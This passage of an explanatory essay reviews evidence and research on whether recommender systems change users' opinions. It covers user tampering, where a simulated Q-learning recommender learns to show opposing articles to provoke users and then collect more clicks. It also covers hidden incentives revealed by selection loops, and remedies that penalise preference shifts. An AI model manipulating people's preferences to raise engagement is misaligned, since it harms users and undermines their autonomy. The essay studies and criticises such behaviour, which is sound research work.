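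This is an association in a small group. Some of the 52 may have answered the second survey differently only by chance, and the viewing histories do not show whether YouTube had recommended a video or the viewer had searched for it. The anger in their viewing also fell by roughly 30% over the year, whereas a rabbit hole would increase it. Most of the channels they favoured were news channels, including CNN, Fox, MSNBC and *The Ben Shapiro Show*, and did not look much like extremist propaganda.

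Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people to test how recommendations affect beliefs. In three of them, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered some people two videos from each side of the issue, and offered others three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other. In the other experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level.

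The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had minimal effects on their political attitudes. The increasingly extreme sequences also had little effect on attitudes. These sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. They also cannot rule out that YouTube radicalised people before the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

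### Two fake accounts on Instagram

A small audit closely resembles the story of the fitness videos. *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026) describes two Instagram accounts that researchers created for the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. One account posed as someone interested in wellness and the other as someone interested in fitness and discipline, and both followed only mainstream creators. The researchers used each account for 45 minutes a day on three days in May 2026, and say they did not like, share, save or comment on anything conspiratorial or antisemitic.

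The wellness account received 59 videos that the researchers could classify, and they judged 32.2% of them to be coded or explicit antisemitism. For the fitness account, the figure was 24% of 71 videos, or 17 videos, all from the third day. The material included English translations of Hitler's speeches.

If the recordings are accurate, Instagram can show such material to a new user within days of their following mainstream fitness accounts, which is hard to defend. But the audit cannot establish how often this happens, because it covers two accounts and has no comparison account that followed, say, cookery or gardening. Its categories are also broad. The level Marks labels coded antisemitism includes claims that Covid was a hoax and that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and a person can make either claim without referring to Jews.

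The researchers may also have influenced the results without meaning to. They had to record each video's link, and Instagram could have counted the extra seconds on screen as interest. An ordinary user might have swiped past the first conspiracy clip, and the feed might then have moved on to something else.

More accounts and better categories would fix some of these problems. But fake accounts have no opinions or reactions, so audits that use them can measure only what the system recommends, not whether it changes what people believe.

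### How responses become training data

A real user's reactions matter for another reason, which is that the system learns from them. The loop has four steps.

1. The system shows a user some items.
2. The user watches, skips, likes or replies.
3. The platform records these responses, and engineers use them to update the model.
4. The updated model chooses the next items.

A model learns most about the kinds of item it shows. If it predicts early on that a user has no interest in a subject, it rarely shows that subject, so the user has few chances to prove the prediction wrong. The model can't correct a wrong prediction until something changes what the feed shows.

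*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign to get people to go to bed, run as an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The company asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small constant to these videos' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The boost ended for each user as soon as one of the videos appeared in their feed.

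The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the others. Instead of going to bed earlier, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. during the campaign week, and 2.18% more overall. Their night-time use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

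Luo and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. Some users enjoyed celebrity videos that the system had seldom shown them, and their responses gave it new data. Their feeds then contained more celebrity entertainment and more of the other subjects that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games, anime and sport. Time spent watching live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change. This counts against the simpler explanation that the celebrities made people like the app more overall.

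The explanation is plausible, but the researchers only inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds. They expected the effect to be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. People who stay up later may also want different videos, which could explain part of the change in their feeds.

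The same loop could make the feed of the man with the fitness videos harsher while his opinions stay the same, because the model has more data about what holds his attention. The loop can also make a feed milder. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, automated accounts with the viewing histories of real extremist users switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the old history.

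### Which claims the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see. There is also good evidence that systems recommend material that matches partisan viewers' politics, and that some viewers find conspiratorial or extremist channels through these recommendations. There is little evidence that recommendations typically become more and more extreme, at least on YouTube in recent years.

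The X experiment shows that several weeks of an algorithmic feed can shift opinions on current issues. It covered one platform during one summer, and neither the Meta experiments nor the short YouTube sessions showed a similar effect, though they were designed to answer somewhat different questions.

No experiment described here shows that a recommender system radicalised anyone. This is evidence against mass radicalisation, but radicalisation is rare and the experiments measure averages, so they could easily have missed a small rate that would still be serious. If an algorithmic feed turned one user in a thousand into a supporter of political violence, that would be 100,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. In the X experiment, about 600 people switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, so on average fewer than one of them would have been affected.

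Even a precise figure for the harm would be little evidence of motive. The sleep campaign's stated purpose was to reduce late-night use, but it had the opposite effect. Someone who saw only the 14.75% might have concluded that the company had designed the reminders to keep people awake. Malicious intent can also exist without any measurable effect, as when a propagandist tries to do harm but fails to persuade anybody.

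The tilt on X is just as ambiguous, because the experiment's results would look the same whether somebody had chosen the tilt or it had emerged from a formula that rewards replies. Elon Musk owned the platform at the time and endorsed Trump about a year later, so a reader might suspect that he had ordered the tilt. But researchers found that Twitter's first algorithmic feed, which the company introduced in 2016 under different ownership, already favoured right-wing content.

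None of these experiments tested whether a recommender system would still recommend the same videos if changing the viewer's opinions did not increase engagement. We would need to know that to tell whether the system is more like the baker or the robber in the earlier examples.

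## How learning from long-term reward can make changing the user pay

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses algorithms that maximise click-through in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book about keeping AI under human control. He argues that such an algorithm can do better than showing people what they already like to click on if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", since it is easier to choose items for a predictable person. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and concludes that the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

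The person who started *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing systems did. They argued that changing people is hard, so any benefit from it would be lost among random variation in behaviour and the larger gains from showing people what they will click on anyway. They also distinguished informing people from changing what they want. A viewer introduced to a new YouTube channel may watch its videos for months, which benefits the system, but he may have liked that sort of video all along.

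Field evidence did not settle the matter. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) called the evidence for these effects mixed and noted that almost every research paper seemed to define them differently.

Russell's argument also requires training that credits a recommendation for clicks that come much later. A formula that scores each item only on the immediate response gives no credit for changing the user.

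### Reinforcement learning in a feed

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, can give this credit. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes how engineers set up recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem with five parts.

- The state is what the system has on record about the user at a given moment, such as the number of clicks on each category of article in the last hour, six hours and day.
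- The action is the item, or set of items, that the system shows next.
- The reward is a number that follows each action, usually based on engagement. A click might earn 1 and no click 0.
- The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after a given action. It depends on how the user behaves, and the system can learn about it only by experience.
- The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

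The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make this total as large as possible:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts and the system is myopic. If γ is 0.999, a click thirty recommendations from now counts about 97% as much as a click now.

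In an invented example, a user has a 50% chance of clicking on any calm clip, and calm clips do not change him. He has only a 20% chance of clicking on a provocative clip, but after seeing it he clicks on 60% of similar clips. Showing him the provocative clip loses an average of 0.3 clicks now and gains 0.1 at every later step. A myopic system would never show it. If he keeps using the feed indefinitely, showing it produces a higher discounted total of clicks when the discount factor γ is above 0.75. Over 30 recommendations with hardly any discounting, showing only calm clips produces an average of 15 clicks, while showing the provocative clip and then similar ones produces 17.6.

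Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, can find such a policy without any representation of the user's beliefs. For each state *s* and action *a*, the program keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each recommendation it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state *s*′. Suppose that users click more after the provocative clip. The states that follow the clip then acquire high estimates, and each update passes part of that value back to the clip. To the program, the clip is an action that tends to lead to profitable states, and it contains nothing about why.

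On a large platform, random variation is less of an obstacle than the forum post suggests. Suppose one provocative clip raises a viewer's chance of clicking on a later clip from 5% to 5.1%. Nobody could detect this in one person, but comparing two groups of about 380,000 people could distinguish it from chance, and the largest platforms have hundreds of millions of users. The post's point about larger gains elsewhere is stronger. A system will learn to give up 0.3 of a click today only if the later gain is real and lasts, and the algorithm can trace it to that clip among the hundreds the viewer saw.

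### When an incentive exists but the system does not learn it

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how an algorithm's behaviour can change the data it receives, an effect they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender system can cause such a shift by changing what its users are interested in, or by changing who its users are, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. Either change can raise the system's accuracy without making it better at predicting the original users.

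Such shifts are not always bad. A good collision alarm also changes its own data, because drivers brake when they hear it and the predicted crash does not happen.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things one might mean by saying that a system has an incentive to behave in some way.

- The incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance.
- The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
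- The incentive is pursued if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

The incentive to drive away unpredictable users, for example, exists whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. It can stay hidden from a myopic learner, which is not rewarded for who turns up tomorrow. A learner that is rewarded for this may still not pursue the incentive, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or because better predictions may increase its reward more. Russell gives reasons to think that a click-maximising system has an incentive to make people extreme, but he goes straight from there to claiming that systems pursue it.

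The researchers designed two "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal an incentive. The tasks are so simple that a learner would very likely pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at every step and is penalized by the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each if only the current step counts. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and is trivial to predict. The high guess adds a little over 0.25 to the expected penalty now but removes the other number's variance from the next step's penalty. The more often a program makes the high guess, the worse it does on the test, because the researchers want it to predict the numbers well without making them easier to predict.

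The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous choice. It receives these rewards:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last time | −1 | −½ |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set γ to 0, so a program that works as intended should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means that later rewards have shaped the program's behaviour.

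Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop and a large population, the learners often failed the tests, although the rewards and the value of γ had not changed.

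The prisoner's dilemma shows why. The outer loop ranks the learners by their reward in the last round of each interval. In that round, a learner that has been cooperating scores 0 and a learner that has been defecting scores −½, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each learner's training takes no account of future reward, but selection depends on results that have built up over several rounds. Failures were more common with larger populations, where an unusual cooperator is more likely to appear, and with shorter intervals, which allow more rounds of selection.

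Setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even without an outer loop. A Q-learning program with γ at 0 came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Because it usually repeated its last choice, it tended to be cooperating when it received the good rewards from its earlier cooperation. This happened only under particular starting conditions.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting a type of article at the top of a user's page increased that user's interest in it, and users with more interest in the top article were more likely to return. The recommender model learned only to predict the next click. When the researchers added an outer loop that selected models for accuracy, accuracy rose faster, and the users' interests and the make-up of the audience changed faster. Within a few hundred steps the audience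 typically consisted of a single type of user.

The researchers programmed users to change in response to articles, so the simulation cannot show that real readers change in this way. In the simulation, the outer loop increased the change, but only among models with an accuracy above 60% and only when the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

### Company experiments as a possible outer loop

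Platforms use A/B tests to choose between versions of a feed. They give one random group of users the current version and another a modified one, compare the groups on measures such as time spent and whether people come back, and keep the version that does better. This looks much like population-based training, but the comparison is an inference, since Krueger and colleagues did not study any company's tests.

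Suppose engineers test a new version of a ranking model that, like the old one, predicts only the next response. The new version happens to recommend slightly more of a genre that turns casual viewers into devoted ones. After six weeks, more of its users are coming back, so the company adopts it and tests the next version against it. After fifty such tests, the feed may have become good at producing devoted viewers, although training never rewarded any model for doing so and no employee asked for it.

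Changes to ranking can have lasting effects like this. The celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform increased night-time use for weeks after the campaign ended, and they would have looked like a success in a test that measured only retention.

The resemblance has limits. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to a thousand learners and selected among them every few steps, while a company compares a handful of versions over days or weeks, so its selection is much weaker. A six-week test also cannot reward a change in a person that takes a year to improve the measured results. Finally, people decide which version to keep, and they can use complaints, surveys and news coverage to reject one that raises retention in an objectionable way, whereas the outer loop in the simulations selected only on a score.

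Selecting for retention may also favour material that people are glad to have seen. Milli and colleagues expected to find this on Twitter, but found that its feed showed angrier posts.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with a technique they call context swapping. They rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that any benefit from one learner's behaviour went to whichever learner came next. A company could do something similar by randomly moving users between versions during a test, though this would make long-term benefits of any kind harder to measure. Context swapping worked in both unit tests, but it had no significant effect on the drift in the simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies of the audience growing apart, so that what suited one no longer suited another.

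### User tampering

Training a recommender system by reinforcement learning with a high discount factor γ can reveal the incentive to change users without an outer loop, because the training credits actions for later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system manipulates a user's opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

Their analysis starts from the fact that users with identical records can have different interests. In their example, Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any accurate account of what happens next must therefore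 include a variable for the interests behind the clicks, which Kasirzadeh and Evans write as θ. The system never observes θ, but θ affects what the user does, and the articles the user reads may affect θ.

They then draw a causal diagram and trace the routes by which a recommendation can affect reward.

- On the intended route, a recommendation leads to a response, the system records the response, and the response earns a reward.
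- On the tampering route, a recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed interests affect responses to later recommendations, and those responses earn rewards.

Kasirzadeh and Evans borrow the idea of an instrumental goal from earlier research on the incentives of AI agents. A system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the system's expected reward. They use this definition to define two properties.

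1. User tampering is learnable for a system if the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some point in time.
2. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same learning process would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

A system can satisfy the definition of learnability and still never exploit tampering, for the same reasons Krueger and colleagues give for why learners fail to pursue some incentives. The definition of exploitation is stricter because it compares what the system does with what it would have done if it could not change people. Outsiders could not easily make this comparison on a real platform, since nobody can stop videos from affecting viewers.

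Neither definition mentions harm. A language-learning app that recommends an easy story today so that the learner will enjoy a harder one next week exploits user tampering if it has learned to do this from reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their definitions do not distinguish a viewer who has changed his mind from one who has found a channel he was always going to like. The definitions identify systems whose recommendations depend on changing the user, but someone still has to judge whether the change is bad.

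Correcting the reward function would not remove the problem. Researchers have studied a related fault called reward function tampering, in which a system alters how its own results are scored. In a feed, a click earns 1 before and after the user changes, so the scoring stays fixed while the user's behavior changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several known remedies for reward function tampering therefore do not carry over. These remedies assume that the recorded data contain no trace of the hidden variable, which in a feed is the user's interests. But a recommender system learns from clicks because they reflect those interests.

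### A simulation in which provoking people pays

To find out whether a learning algorithm would exploit tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that makes 30 recommendations to each user, one after another. Each recommendation is a political article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five types of user start with different probabilities of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
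|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing articles. The centrist does not react this way to either kind of article. The researchers capped every probability at 0.75 to keep users from clicking on everything.

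The recommender was a Q-learning program with γ set to 0.999. Its state was six numbers, which recorded how many articles from each source it had recommended and how many of those the user had clicked on. It received a reward of 1 for each click. It was not given the user's type or the fact that users could change.

The program learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses revealed their type. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it recommended mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than at the start. For right-wing users it learned the same strategy with the sides reversed. For the centrist, it mostly recommended what the user already liked and did not try to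 provoke them. It used the same three phases on four types of user that it had not been trained on.

Provoking the user first can produce more clicks overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each opposing article raises the probability by 20%. Four right-wing articles would then take the strong-left user from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75. A program that recommended those four and then 26 left-wing articles would get about 20 clicks, compared with 12 if it recommended 30 left-wing articles.

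Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a recommender that chose at random, and with a crude baseline that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article. They find it worrying that the program learned the manipulative strategy every time they retrained it, even though the baseline, a safer strategy, earned similar rewards.

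The baseline also provoked people, because about three of every ten random articles come from the opposing side. With the invented figure of 20%, those three would already raise the strong-left user's probability to 0.69. The similar scores could mean that deliberate provocation added little, but they may only mean that the baseline provoked people by accident almost as effectively as the program did by learning. A third comparison, with a baseline that never showed an opposing article, would have been useful.

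The most important limitation is that the researchers built the polarising response into the simulated users. They based it on studies finding that people who see a lot of content from the other side can become more attached to their own, but they chose its form and simplified it heavily. The simulation therefore shows that if people respond this way, an ordinary learning algorithm can discover and use the response. It is not evidence that real people respond so strongly or reliably, and when Liu and colleagues tested slanted recommendations on real people for short periods, participants' attitudes barely changed.

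The simulated strategy also looks nothing like the feed of the man with the fitness videos, which moved step by step in one direction. A system following that strategy would have spent a while showing him feminist or pro-immigration clips that annoyed him, then returned to the clips he liked. But a real feed that shows people posts they hate isn't necessarily following such a strategy. On X, a heavy weight on replies could produce the same pattern without any learning from long-term reward.

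### Long-horizon learning on real platforms

Platforms use reinforcement learning. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of optimising for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, and credits work by YouTube, Meta and others with significant gains in real-world performance. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems into its platform.

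Not all of these systems choose posts. One reply in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* cited a Facebook paper on using deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. The reply suggested that, at least in theory, the system would have an incentive to change users' preferences if its state included features causally connected to those preferences. But it was unclear from the paper, the reply noted, whether a myopic method would have worked as well. A system that decides when to notify people has far fewer ways to influence their politics than one that chooses what they watch.

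On its own, the formula that X published in 2026 is myopic, because nothing in it refers to what the viewer will do next month. But if the people who set its weights choose them by testing which ones bring users back, future rewards influence the formula through those tests.

Reinforcement learning can also raise engagement without changing anyone's preferences. It may learn to space out similar posts so that viewers don't get bored, or to occasionally try a new subject because some viewers turn out to like it. So the gains companies report do not show that their systems raise engagement by changing people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Gauthier and colleagues have since found that switching on X's algorithm both raised engagement and moved opinions, but they could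 not determine from their experiment whether the change in opinion had contributed to the engagement.

Company research suggests that the most engaging feed is not always the one that strengthens users' preferences most. Facebook (2021) reported research showing that a recommender system can amplify certain users' preferences. When the company tried a measure to counter this, the affected users saw less problematic content and overall engagement rose by 2%. However, the company was reporting on its own product.

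### Estimating and penalising changes in preference

The simplest remedy is to make the system myopic, which removes its incentive to change users for later reward. But a myopic system can still change users' preferences as a side effect of optimizing for the next click. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would change users before releasing it, judge whether those changes are acceptable, and train the system to avoid the unacceptable ones.

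To estimate the changes, they train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers each user's preferences from those choices and predicts how they will develop. Designers can then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop with a recommender that nobody has yet deployed.

It is harder to say which changes are unwanted, since people change their tastes all the time. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes, and instead list a few "safe shifts" and treat large departures from them as suspect. One candidate is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way preferences would develop if the user saw randomly chosen items. They measure the distance between the actual shift and a safe one as

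D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ]

where xₜ is the item the user chose at time *t*, uₜ describes the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ describes the preferences he would have had under the safe shift. Each product gives the value of the item to a person with those preferences. If the man with the fitness videos enjoys his feed in December, but the person he would otherwise have become would have disliked it, D is large.

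They add two terms to the usual training objective that reward the system for items the user would have valued with his initial preferences and with his natural ones. They tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain preferences, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement per simulated session, judged by three sets of preferences.

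| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user ended up with at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty got the most engagement by moving users' preferences into one region. Judged by their original preferences, users would have found its choices worthless. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, reinforcement learning stayed much closer to what users had originally wanted.

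Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49 and also below the myopic system's score. Few companies would accept such a loss. However, the researchers designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and the loss may be much smaller on a real platform. The Facebook experiment suggests that there may sometimes be no loss.

The method also has to work without direct access to anyone's preferences. When the researchers replaced the true model of users with their learned one, the estimates were wrong, sometimes by a lot, but the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. Real users are more complicated than simulated ones, and the method has to assume a rule linking preferences to choices.

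Random recommendations are an imperfect way to define natural shifts. On a platform full of conspiracy videos, a random selection would include many of them, so the "natural" user might drift towards them. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations only to approximate a person who could see everything on the platform and choose freely. Their method will also penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts is complete. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who develops an interest in politics for reasons of his own. A system tied to an old model of his preferences would keep showing him very little politics and serve him badly.

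Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit on influence instead of a penalty. They compare a user's expected preferences under a recommender with those under a baseline policy, and write the distance between the two at time *t* as Δ(*t*). A recommender is acceptable only if

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ B and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*.

B limits the total influence over a period, and δ limits the influence at each step. With a penalty, a system can still make a large change if the engagement gained outweighs the penalty, but these limits prevent that.

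Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch and leave open the distance measure, the baseline, and the values of B and δ. Two features of the formula would need attention before anyone used it. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) measures how far the user has already moved from the baseline, so the formula would allow a sudden change within the cap. The formula also compares expected preferences, so it could show no influence from a policy that was equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, because the two outcomes average out in the middle.

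Setting any such limit also requires deciding whose judgement counts. In January the man with the fitness videos would have been appalled by the feed he enjoys in December. Kanwal and Tran describe later work by Carroll and others that addresses this by accepting a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. This rule is so strict that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes.

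Kanwal and Tran point out that a baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation but fails people who are already heading toward addiction or violence. If the man's friends were drawing him into an extremist group, a feed that kept him close to his baseline would not slow him down, and one designed to change his mind could exceed its budget.

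## Tests for whether a system intends an outcome

Even if the feed changed the man with the fitness videos and he watched more afterwards, the system might not have intended the change. Similarly, a shopkeeper who plays the radio for his own pleasure may find that customers stay longer. Showing intent would require showing that the system chose the clips because of the effect they would have on the man. Several tests for this do not require the system to be conscious.

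### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, a strategy he called the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its position and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. For example, people who know nothing about a chess computer's program can still expect it to take an undefended queen, because they assume it knows where the pieces are and wants to win. In Dennett's view, a system that this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, because being predictable in this way is all it takes to have them.

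We can predict what a recommender system will show by treating it as if it had goals and beliefs. For example, if we assume that the system wants a viewer to keep watching and believes that he will respond as similar viewers did, we can predict that after three clips about discipline it will offer him a fourth.

The intentional stance also works on a thermostat, which we can treat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that it is at 17. Most people don't think thermostats have wants, so they doubt that successful prediction is enough to show that a system has them. Dennett accepted that there is no sharp line between thermostats and people, but he thought the stance added nothing where a simpler description predicts just as well. We can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs or desires, because it is a switch that closes when the room gets cold. A large recommender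 system is different, because nobody could predict its behavior by reading through its parameters.

Carroll, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that any behaviour perfectly satisfies some objective, because someone can write one that awards 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else. Every system, even a stone lying still, would then count as pursuing an objective. One remedy they suggest is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Keep people watching" sums up millions of recommendations in three words. But if a system chooses at random and happens to push one man towards extremism, an objective that explained this would have to specify the man and the occasion, and would be about as long as a list of what the system did.

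Several short objectives may fit the same behavior. If harsh clips hold a viewer's attention, a system that aims to keep him watching and one that aims to make him an extremist would both recommend them. If motorcycle videos held him longer than political ones, the first system would recommend motorcycle videos and the second would recommend political ones. A test of intent therefore has to consider what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise.

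### Direct and oblique intent in law

Lawyers have more practice than computer scientists at inferring aims from conduct. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American criminal law, partly because he wants programmers to mean the same thing by intent as a court would. Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

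1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had some other action that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

An agent can intend an outcome that is unlikely, or one that it fails to bring about. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill his target. In English law, a person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible from the start.

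Ashton adds two conditions from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The first is that anyone who intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it. In a 1960 English case, the court held that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official. The second is commitment, which separates intentions from wishes. Someone in London can wish to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow, but cannot intend to fly to both. An algorithm that no longer learns arguably meets this condition, because its policy determines what it will do in each situation.

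Oblique intent covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, but he knows they are virtually certain if the bomb explodes. English juries may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was virtually certain and he realised this. The bomb might fail to explode, so Ashton counts a result as obliquely intended if it is almost certain to follow when the plan succeeds. A baker who knows that his vans will wake the family next door obliquely intends to wake them, even if he would prefer that they slept.

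The alternative in the fourth condition of direct intent is very broad. Ashton includes it because courts infer aims from choices. A man of sound mind who knowingly fires a loaded gun at somebody's head can't plausibly deny that he meant harm. Read literally, however, the alternative would also mean that the bomber directly intended the passengers' deaths, since leaving the bomb at home would have been less likely to kill them. Nearly every harm that an agent foresaw and could have avoided would then count as directly intended, leaving little for oblique intent to cover.

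The oblique definition of intent requires a result to be nearly certain, which is hard to apply to a recommender system. If the feed turns one viewer in a thousand into a supporter of violence, this is very unlikely to happen to any particular viewer but almost certain to happen to somebody on a platform with millions of users. Whether the definition is met depends on whether the relevant result is the radicalisation of a particular viewer or of at least one viewer.

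The more basic difficulty is that both definitions require foresight. They use the agent's own estimate of what its actions cause, and a model that predicts clicks does not estimate anyone's future politics. Q-learning is harder to classify, because it learns which actions lead to reward without predicting what happens in between. Ashton thinks such methods plan implicitly, since later rewards feed back into their estimates. If that counts as foresight, a Q-learning recommender could intend the later clicks. Whether it would intend the changes in people that produce those clicks is less clear. The changes are a necessary step, which is enough to meet Ashton's definition of an intended means, but he also holds that an agent can intend only what it is, or could be, aware of.

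Courts can look inside an algorithm for evidence of intent, which they cannot do with a person. An English judge once reminded jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent. Experts can read every number in a recommender model, but the numbers are not labelled with what they represent, such as "this viewer's opinions".

### The causal definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

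In the main example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. The test has three steps.

1. Take an alternative action, such as leaving the garage alone.
2. Suppose that the alternative would also bring about the outcome in question, and change nothing else.
3. Check whether the alternative is now at least as good for Bob.

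Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, he intends to get the money, because he would rather keep his garage if the insurer would pay anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still need the fire to get paid even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A court applying Ashton's definitions could find that he obliquely intended to destroy it. The two accounts agree about Bob's reasons but differ over whether "intend" should cover harms that he foresaw and did not need. Ward and colleagues state that they are defining direct intent only.

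The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it has finished. If any of these were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could skip that step, so by this definition it intends all of them.

Three refinements deal with harder cases:

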